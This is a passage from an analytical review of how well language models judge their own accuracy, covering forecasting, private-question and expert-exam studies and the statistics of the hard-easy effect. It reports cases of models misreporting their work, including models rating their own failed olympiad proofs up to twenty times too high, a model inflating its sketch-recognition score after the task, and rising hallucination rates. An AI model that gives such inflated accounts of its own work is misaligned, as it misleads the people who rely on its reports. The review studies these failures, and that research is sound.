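All 11 models that could have known some outcomes were more accurate on those than on later ones. Their accuracy on later outcomes ranged from 38% to 58%, not far from a coin toss.

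Douven also measured how far the forecasts lay from 0.5. Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro gave significantly more extreme probabilities when the outcome came before their cutoff. The Claude models did not, although their accuracy also rose. Douven describes the Gemini result as overconfident retrieval of known outcomes and suggests that calibration training kept the Claude models' forecasts from becoming more extreme.

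The numbers suggest a less favorable interpretation of the Claude result. A model that is more often right about known outcomes should be more confident about them. Confidence in a yes-or-no forecast equals 0.5 plus the forecast's distance from 0.5, so if that distance stays the same while accuracy falls, overconfidence grows by the same amount as accuracy falls. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that would be 26 percentage points. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that its confidence stayed exactly constant, but this pattern is what we would expect if the claim were true.

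It could still arise if the later questions were harder. Douven didn't match the two groups for difficulty, but the experiment allows a rough check. Five of the models were small enough to run on a local computer, and for four of these the training data ended before any of the outcomes. Those four should therefore score worse on newer questions only if those questions are harder. Douven averaged the forecasts of the local models and those of the ten larger cloud models separately, then calculated Brier scores for both averages.

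| | Main set (208 questions) | Outcomes after 1 September 2025 (94 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Local models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Cloud models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Local score worse by | 35.8% | 8.9% |

The local models did about equally well on both sets, while the cloud models lost most of their lead. When Douven used only the 48 newer questions from the main set, the lead was 13.4%, which is still far below 35.8%. This suggests that the cloud models' advantage came largely from knowing outcomes. The check has a weakness, though, because forecasts that already score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, may not get much worse on harder questions. The cloud models also had more recent background knowledge about many of the older questions, even where they didn't know the outcome.

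On the 94 newer questions, every individual model had a Brier score above 0.264, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The models were therefore overconfident about events they couldn't have known about, because their more confident forecasts were wrong too often. All 15 models also scored above 0.25 on the main set, so their poor calibration wasn't limited to the newer questions.

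### Markets with real money

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the regulated exchange Kalshi whose outcomes all came after 1 October 2025. Each model reasoned about the question, answered yes or no and then stated its confidence in the same response, so the confidence figures are after-the-fact estimates.

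| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 |

All five were overconfident, and answers given with more than 90% confidence were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Most of the gaps between confidence and accuracy are still smaller than those for advance estimates on public coding tasks. This is partly because each question has two possible answers, so confidence in the chosen answer can only range from 50% to 100%.

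Nel reports a much worse result for GPT-5.2, an expected calibration error of 0.395, and concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. That figure probably comes from a scoring error. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once. It was evidently stating its confidence in its own answer, but Nel's calculation treated a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". The mean confidences in the table aren't affected.

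A model could express low confidence when it had little information. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 4 of 11 cryptocurrency questions right, but its Brier score on them was 0.24, which means it kept most of its probabilities fairly close to 50%.

KalshiBench has no older questions for comparison, although Nel's full collection of 1,531 goes back to September 2021. GPT-5.2's training cutoff is also uncertain. Nel puts it at October 2025, while Douven puts it at September 2024. If the later date is right, some outcomes that Douven counted as new to GPT-5.2 may have been in its training data, and the real effect on its accuracy could be larger than 26 points.

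### New games between familiar teams

Forecasts about football games and film awards were less overconfident. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on National Football League games in the 2023–24 season and on nine categories of the 2024 Oscars. Both groups received background information, such as team records and film reviews. They rated their confidence after each forecast and, at the end, before anyone knew the outcomes, estimated how many of their forecasts would prove correct.

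ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67.1% of the football games right and got 66.4%. Google's Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%. On the Oscars, ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 5.8 categories right and got 5.2, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra estimated 6.1 and got 6.1. People were slightly underconfident about football and overconfident about the Oscars.

These models are several generations old, and the samples were small (134 to 150 forecasts per model and task), but good calibration on unknown outcomes was still possible. This is likely because only the outcomes were new. Their training data probably covered how often favourites win, which is enough to estimate an average success rate without knowing which favourites will lose. The low AUROC values for football, 0.55 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.60 for Bard, fit this explanation. Cash and colleagues had no comparable set of older events.

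### Two hundred private questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfidenceBench, a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions that the lead author wrote by hand and kept private. Fifteen models went through the set three times, giving each answer and the probability that it was correct in a single response. A human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

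A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models did worse than this. But this baseline is odd, because it is easier to predict the results of a guesser who is right a quarter of the time than those of a model that is right two-thirds of the time. A fairer standard is $a(1 - a)$, the score a model would get by always stating its own accuracy $a$. The last column of the table gives this score.

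| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
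| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, 12 of the 15 models gave useful confidence ratings, a better result than GLM-5.2's on public command-line tasks. Timing may explain much of the difference, since the models in ConfidenceBench could work on a question before they rated their answer.

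The questions fall into four categories of 50, and being private didn't make them equally unfamiliar:

- **Mathematics** questions require precise calculation, such as multiplying one decimal digit of a square root by another root. Nearly all models were accurate and well calibrated.
- **Spatial reasoning** questions describe physical situations, such as what happens to a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident here.
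- **Word lookup** questions ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these too. Several OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models often refused to answer, mostly on copyright grounds, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.
- **Unknowable** questions concern details that a model has no way to find out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The stronger models usually stated 25% but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident.

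The unknowable questions are the clearest counterexample to the claim, because the answers are missing from the training data and the models were still not overconfident. The models probably beat chance because some answers, such as common kiosk colours, are more plausible than others. But these questions are easy to recognise as unanswerable. A question that looks like one the model can answer is a harder test. The word lookup questions come closer to this, since the books are famous but the exact position of a word is hard to recall.

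Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, which is also evidence against the claim. ConfidenceBench has no public questions of equal difficulty, so it can't show whether the models would have rated themselves differently on familiar questions.

### Estimates before and after private trivia

Cash and colleagues provide a rarer kind of evidence, estimates made in advance on questions about facts that weren't online. In one study, people and chatbots answered 22 new trivia questions about public facts, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in a season. In another, they answered 30 questions about details of an unnamed university, such as its sports teams' grades and its bookstore prices. The university supplied some of the data privately, and a research assistant collected the rest by hand.

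Every question had two possible answers. After a few practice questions with feedback, each participant estimated how many of the coming questions they would get right, then made another estimate afterwards. The table gives the averages as percentages of the questions.

| | Estimate before | Correct | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public facts** | | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 78% | 63% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 67% | 60% | 62% |
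| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67% | 45% | 75% |
| People | 51% | 52% | 44% |
| **Private facts** | | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 76% | 54% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 47% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63% | 64% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| People | 60% | 52% | 56% |

Two models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5, took part in both studies. For both models, overconfidence in the advance estimates was about 6 points higher on the private facts. This would support the claim if people hadn't also shifted by about 10 points, from slight underconfidence to overconfidence. People had no training data that covered one set and excluded the other, so the questions themselves may have led to higher estimates relative to the results. Cash and colleagues didn't match the two sets for difficulty.

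Claude Sonnet 3.7's estimate of its overall score on the private facts was almost exact, but its AUROC was only 0.52, so its predictions barely distinguished the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. The football forecasts showed the same pattern.

Answering the questions didn't reliably make the models' estimates of their scores more accurate. The Gemini models' estimates were too high beforehand and rose afterwards. The most extreme case was a drawing game that used new sketches by amateurs. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognise 10 of 20 sketches, recognised about one, and then estimated that it had recognised 14. ChatGPT-4 predicted 13.2 and recognised 12.5, but then raised its estimate to 16.1.

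### Old questions, new questions and new wording

A direct comparison of older and newer benchmarks may support the claim less strongly than it first appears to. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) tested five models on questions about data tables from two public sets, WikiTableQuestions from 2015 and TableBench from 2025. The models stated their confidence with their answers.

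| | Accuracy, 2015 set | Accuracy, 2025 set | ECE, 2015 set | ECE, 2025 set | AUROC, 2015 set | AUROC, 2025 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 36% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% | 32% | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | 33% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 27% | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 37% | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

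Calibration error roughly doubled in four of the models. But TableBench is much harder, as the fall in accuracy shows, so the comparison can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. AUROC rose in the same four models, so their confidence better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones on the newer questions.

GPT-4o was poorly calibrated even on the older set, WikiTableQuestions, where its mean confidence was 99.5% and its accuracy was 76%. Voss considers it almost certain that leading models saw this set in training. Voss argues that this contamination probably inflated confidence and that the measured overconfidence is therefore a conservative estimate. That follows only if contamination raised accuracy more than it raised confidence. If a model recognised a question without recalling its answer, its confidence would rise more than its accuracy, and the estimate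 would be too high.

Comparing a model's performance on the same task under two conditions avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment on a graduate economics exam, uses this design. Whatever the model has memorised about the task affects both conditions and cancels out, so the comparison can't show how memorisation affects confidence.

Rewording a public question comes closer to isolating the effect, because it removes the familiar text but requires the same knowledge. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* applies this test to 100 MMLU questions and six models. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The experiment measured only accuracy, but if the models' confidence stayed the same, their overconfidence would grow by those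 amounts. Indirect wording can also make a question harder to understand, so a model that has never seen the originals would be a useful control, as the local models were in Douven's experiment. Similarly, for programming problems sorted by date, a model trained before any of them were written could show whether the newer ones are harder.

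## How confident are frontier models on expert-level problems?

Language models have shown some of their largest recorded calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. In early 2025, these errors ranged from 73 to 89 percentage points. They have since fallen, but for many models this is mainly because they now get more answers right. The early figures are also hard to interpret because the organisers kept only questions that the models of the time had failed.

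### Building an exam that models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Every question needed a single, checkable answer that a quick web search wouldn't find. One asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports, and another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice and 14% include an image.

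People reviewed a question only after language models had failed to answer it correctly. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. All of the models had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of options.

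More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees chose the best of them, and 2,500 public questions remained after a round of corrections. The organisers also hold back a private set.

### From stated confidence to calibration error

Models are prompted to give an explanation, an answer and then a confidence between 0% and 100%, so all of the exam's figures describe confidence stated after answering. Another model, o3-mini, checks the answer against the key and extracts the confidence. If a response contains no confidence, o3-mini is instructed to record 100, which makes a model that leaves it out look completely certain.

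Phan and colleagues report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. Like expected calibration error, it groups answers by stated confidence, but it squares the gap in each bin:

$$E = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The published tables don't include mean confidence, but $E$ limits what it can be. A model's overconfidence can't exceed $E$, because the average of a set of gaps is never larger than their root mean square. If the model is overconfident in every bin, each gap lies between 0 and 1 and is therefore at least as large as its own square, which gives a lower limit too:

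$$E^2 \le \text{overconfidence} \le E$$

GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89 points. By this formula, it was overconfident by 79 to 89 points, so its mean confidence was between 82% and 92%.

### Accuracy rose and the error fell with it

The newest results, from late November 2026, come from Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*. An online encyclopedia article with the same title records Scale's figures for several models on 1 May 2026, and an earlier version of the article records figures for 18 February. The last column below is 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is approximately the error the model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

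| | Date | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | early 2025 | 4.1% | 84 | 96 |
| o1 | early 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | early 2025 | 8.5% | 73 | 92 |
| o3-mini, high effort (text only) | early 2025 | 13.4% | 80 | 87 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
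| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second on the leaderboard | November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First on the leaderboard | November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Between o3-mini and the leading model of November 2026, accuracy rose by 41 points and calibration error fell by 41. This could happen if the newer model solved more questions but stated the same confidence as the older one. Mean confidence was between 77% and 93% for o3-mini and between 70% and 94% for the leading model, so it may not have changed. A falling calibration error is therefore weak evidence of better self-assessment, since even a model that always claims to be certain lowers its error by one point for every point of accuracy it gains.

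Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is only 3 points lower than that of a model that is always certain, although it was among the best-calibrated models on ConfidenceBench's private questions. The errors of GPT-5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro are 18 to 20 points lower than the always-certain model's, so these models must have expressed more doubt, roughly where it was warranted.

The model in second place had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but an error of only 20, which puts its mean confidence between roughly 50% and 67%. Hard questions therefore do not inevitably make models heavily overconfident. This result calls for slight caution, because the model's margin of error implies that Scale scored answers to only about 2,390 of the 2,500 questions, and the missing questions may have been unusually hard.

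A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. The model in 20th place was only 20.3% accurate, but its calibration error of 34 was lower than the leader's. On a separate leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the top model in March 2026 answered 37.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 57. The runner-up was about one point less accurate but had an error of 42.

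These figures also depend on how the tester runs the model. Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*, lists an accuracy of 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 without tools, nearly 11 points above Scale's result. If the model's stated confidence were the same in both settings, its overconfidence would differ by the same amount. Buntz took the numbers from developers' own reports, and all nine rows of the comparison measure task success rather than calibration.

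### Selecting questions by failure

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and solves 500 of them. An exam-maker then keeps only the 500 questions it failed. If the model repeats its answers and confidence ratings on those, it scores 0% with a mean confidence of 50%, so it appears overconfident by 50 percentage points. This gap comes entirely from how the exam-maker selected the questions, since the model's self-assessment hasn't changed.

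How large this effect is depends on whether the model would fail the same questions again. Let $s$ be the model's chance of solving a given question in one attempt. Among the questions it failed once, its expected success rate on a new attempt is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-s]}$$

If $s$ is 0.5 for every question, accuracy on the remaining questions is still 50%, so the selection has no effect. If $s$ is 0 for half of the questions and 1 for the other half, accuracy is 0%, as in the example. If $s$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, accuracy is one third, and the calibrated model appears overconfident by 17 points. On the finished exam, the four models that had screened every question scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers. The low scores show that the models mostly failed the same questions again,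 which is close to the worst case.

In principle, selecting the questions a model failed could make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose such a model stated 81% confidence on 70,000 submitted questions and failed 19% of them, or about 13,000. If the exam kept only those questions, the model would appear overconfident by 81 points, about as much as GPT-4o. GPT-4o surely failed a larger share of the submissions, since contributors were trying to defeat it, so its confidence was probably too high. But we can't tell from its exam score by how much.

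Selection directly affects only the models used for screening. Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not among them, yet their errors ranged from 73 to 87, compared with 83 to 89 for the four screening models. This suggests that most of the overconfidence was real.

Removing exam questions that some models can solve can also make other models look overconfident, if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a newer, calibrated model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and solves 800, while an older model solves 500. The exam-maker keeps the 500 that the older model failed. If the newer model can solve every question the older one solved, it solves 300 of the remaining 500. It scores 60% and appears overconfident by 20 points. If the two models' successes are unrelated, it solves about 400 of the 500, or 80%, which matches its stated confidence. GPT-5.4 Pro,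 Claude Opus 4.7 and other recent models probably fall between these cases, because language models share much of their training data and some of their errors.

The problem could recur in HLE-Rolling, a continually updated variant of the exam. The Center for AI Safety released a new version in September 2026, and Scale Labs notes that the maintainers replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. If they used current models' results to decide which questions were easy, those models' calibration errors on the new version will be inflated.

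### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

Selecting questions that models fail also selects for questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked as failing. If 3% of the 70,000 submissions were faulty, a hypothetical rate, there would be 2,100 faulty questions. If the models failed all of them, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed the screening. Reviewers could catch some of these, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

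In an audit of 200 questions, experts disagreed with the official answer at an estimated rate of 15.4%. The rate was about 18% for a sample from biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Some of these disagreements may reflect a reviewer's mistake. Phan and colleagues report cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question.

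Wrong answer keys distort the results of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose that 15.4% of the keys are wrong, that a model is equally good at these questions and the rest, and that it never matches a wrong key. Its true accuracy is then its measured accuracy divided by 0.846. For GPT-4o in early 2025, this correction raises accuracy only from 2.7% to 3.2%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it raises accuracy from 46.4% to 54.9%, so more than 8 points of apparent overconfidence could come from wrong keys.

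Contamination has the opposite effect, since the 2,500 questions and their answers are public and later models may have memorised some of them. Results on the private set could show this, but Scale Labs does not currently report them.

### Proofs that models grade themselves

New contest problems avoid the selection problem, because the people who set them don't discard the ones that models solve. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shortly after the contest. Human experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about a quarter of the points and every other model less than 5%, yet the models consistently claimed to have solved the problems. When o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the same proofs, they gave scores up to 20 times as high as the human graders did.

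This is also after-the-fact confidence, but the models expressed it in claims and grades rather than probabilities. Calibration error therefore can't be calculated, though the direction of the mistake is clear. The result resembles the one for software patches, where reviewing a finished solution didn't help models separate successes from failures. A proof may read well throughout and still depend on one unjustified step.

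Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would grade their own proofs. Research mathematicians can also avoid the problem by having a model write its proof in a formal language that a computer can check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. A checked proof is reliable no matter how confident the model was, but it doesn't show whether that confidence was justified.

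### Answering or declining

Some factual tests let a model decline to answer, so its choices show something about how it judges its own knowledge, even if it never states a confidence level. One such test is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Among the questions a model didn't get right, the test's hallucination rate is the share that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know.

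The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that this rate rose from 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 50% for Claude Opus 5, so on 50 questions that neither model could answer, Opus 4.8 would give 18 wrong answers and Opus 5 would give 25. Opus 5 still scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the test as a whole, and it tied with Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam at 53%. A model can therefore have more knowledge than its predecessor and still be more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

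The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, though. It can rise because a model has become more confident, or because its developer has trained it to answer at lower confidence. In the contract experiment, too, a model's decisions depended on both its estimates and its threshold. A researcher would need Opus 5's stated confidence on the same questions to tell the two explanations apart.

### Hard for experts or unlike the training data

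An expert-level question may require a rare fact, a long calculation with standard methods or an idea that nobody has published, so it isn't necessarily a novel task. Humanity's Last Exam contains questions of all these kinds. In early 2025, o3-mini answered 18.6% of the text-only mathematics questions correctly but only 5.2% of those in the humanities. Phan and colleagues give calibration errors only for the whole exam, so we can't tell whether the model was less confident in the subjects where it answered fewer questions correctly.

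What counts as hard also changes quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5 later reached 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, so some of the rise may come from the corrections.

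These scores don't measure confidence, but they show how quickly an estimate can go out of date. A model that stated 60% confidence on every Tier 4 problem would have been overconfident by 55 percentage points at the July 2025 success rate and underconfident by 38 at the September 2026 rate. A calibration result for research-level mathematics therefore applies to a particular model at a particular time.

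Some problems that are easy for people are still hard for models. The benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 simple prompts in groups of four, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of individual prompts correctly, but on average they got all four prompts in a group right only 85.8% of the time. That is close to the 89% expected if a model had an independent 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A model that judged its chances by how hard a question is for people would be overconfident about these pictures and, by now, underconfident about much of FrontierMath.

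Interactive puzzles better separate unfamiliarity from expertise because they require little specialist knowledge. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. This was nearly four times the previous record, though GPT-6 Astra has since passed it. On Witness, a private benchmark of similar games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Claude Opus 4.8. It worked out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern would be consistent with training on similar games, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The reported scores for both benchmarks leave out the model's confidence. Asking Opus 5 to estimate its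 score before each game would show whether it expected to do worse when the rules were combined in an unfamiliar way.

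## Does novelty cause the overconfidence, or only difficulty?

Most of the novel tasks on which models were overconfident were also hard for them. If models share the hard-easy effect found in people, difficulty alone could explain the results. Finlay and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried their calibration method on questions outside mathematics. SimpleQA, the set they considered furthest from the training data, was also so hard that accuracy was only about 5%. Poor calibration there could come from the unfamiliar questions, the low success rate or both.

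### Overconfidence with no novelty in it

Suppose a model's mean confidence on a set of tasks depends only on its accuracy:

$$\text{confidence} = 0.45 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy}$$

The model is calibrated where it solves 90% of the tasks, because its confidence there is 0.90. Where it solves 20%, its confidence is 0.55, so it is overconfident by 0.35. If the familiar tasks are the easy ones and the novel tasks are the hard ones, this model fits the claim, even though novelty doesn't appear in the formula. The model would be just as overconfident on familiar tasks that it solved 20% of the time.

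A developer who wants to correct the model's estimates needs to know which explanation is right. If the formula holds for every kind of task, the developer can fit it on hard familiar tasks and use it to calculate accuracy on novel tasks from the model's confidence. Suppose the true success rate on novel tasks is 0.20. If the formula holds, mean confidence is 0.55, and the developer correctly calculates an accuracy of (0.55 − 0.45) / 0.5 = 0.20. But if novelty raises confidence by another 0.10, mean confidence is 0.65 and the same calculation gives 0.40, twice the true success rate.

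### Why confidence might follow accuracy only partway

A forecaster can show this pattern without any bias towards optimism. Suppose a forecaster solves 90% of the questions in one half of a test and 20% in the other, but can't tell which half a question belongs to. The best estimate for every question is then 55%, which is right on average but 35 points too high on the hard half and 35 points too low on the easy half. With some idea of which questions are hard, the forecaster could move the estimates closer to the true rates, which would shrink both errors but not remove them.

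Random error can also look like bias. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, modelled stated probabilities as true judgements plus random error. Suppose half the tasks in a set have a 0.6 chance of success and half have a 0.8 chance, and each stated probability is randomly 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Tasks with a stated probability of 0.9 then have a true chance of 0.8, which looks like overconfidence, and tasks with a stated probability of 0.5 have a true chance of 0.6, which looks like underconfidence. If a researcher groups the tasks by true chance instead, the average estimate in each group equals the true chance. Erev et al. reanalysed three studies of people and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the analysis.

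Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the hard-easy effect appears. Let $a$ be the share of questions that a judge gets right on a test and $f$ the judge's mean confidence, and let both vary from test to test. Overconfidence is $f - a$, and its covariance with accuracy is

$$\text{cov}(a, f - a) = \text{cov}(a, f) - \text{var}(a)$$

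Dividing by $\text{var}(a)$ gives the slope of overconfidence against accuracy:

$$\frac{\text{cov}(a, f)}{\text{var}(a)} - 1 = b - 1$$

Here $b$ is how many points confidence rises when accuracy rises by one point. Any $b$ below 1 produces a hard-easy effect. In the formula above, $b$ is 0.5, so overconfidence grows by half a point for every point that accuracy falls.

Because so many things can push $b$ below 1, Merkle concludes that the cause can't be inferred from the effect. Even a judge who assigns the right probability to every question will show the effect. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly and reports 70% confidence each time, it will sometimes get 12 right and look overconfident by 10 points, and sometimes get 16 right and look underconfident by 10.

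The ends of the confidence scale also contribute to the link between difficulty and overconfidence. An error in reporting confidence can only lower the stated figure at 100% and only raise it at 0%. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, corrected some of their own data on people for this and for chance variation in accuracy. The slope of overconfidence against accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20, and its 95% interval then included zero.

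Some psychologists don't accept that overconfidence is mainly a statistical effect. Harvey (1997) objected that those who call it a regression effect seem to use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), published in *Psychological Review*, directly criticizes Erev's account.

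### Eleven models on six sets of questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, tested 11 models for the hard-easy effect. Five were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, and six were chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On five of the six question sets, each model explained its reasoning, answered and stated its confidence in a single response. On the sixth, HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, and each model rated its confidence in them as if they were its own. All the confidence estimates were therefore made after an answer had been given.

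Overall, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The table gives the average of the 11 models on each set, rounded to whole numbers.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | 10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | 25 |
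| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | 7 |
| HaluEval (supplied answers) | 52% | 69% | 17 |

Weighting these results by the number of questions lowers the overall figures from 88% and 79% to 81% and 72%, but the gap is still 9 points.

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, as the hard-easy effect predicts. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the variation, because overconfidence ranged from 7 to 25 points on the three hardest sets, which were about equally hard. Novelty doesn't obviously explain that spread either, because the logic puzzles come from a well-known public exam.

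Overconfidence on the 86 logic puzzles depended mainly on whether a model could solve them. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) solved about 96% of the puzzles with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37% with a mean confidence of 78%, so their accuracy was 59 points lower but their confidence was only 16 points lower. All the models answered the same puzzles, which were equally public, but some may have seen more of them in training than others, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out familiarity as a cause.

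### Changing only the permitted error

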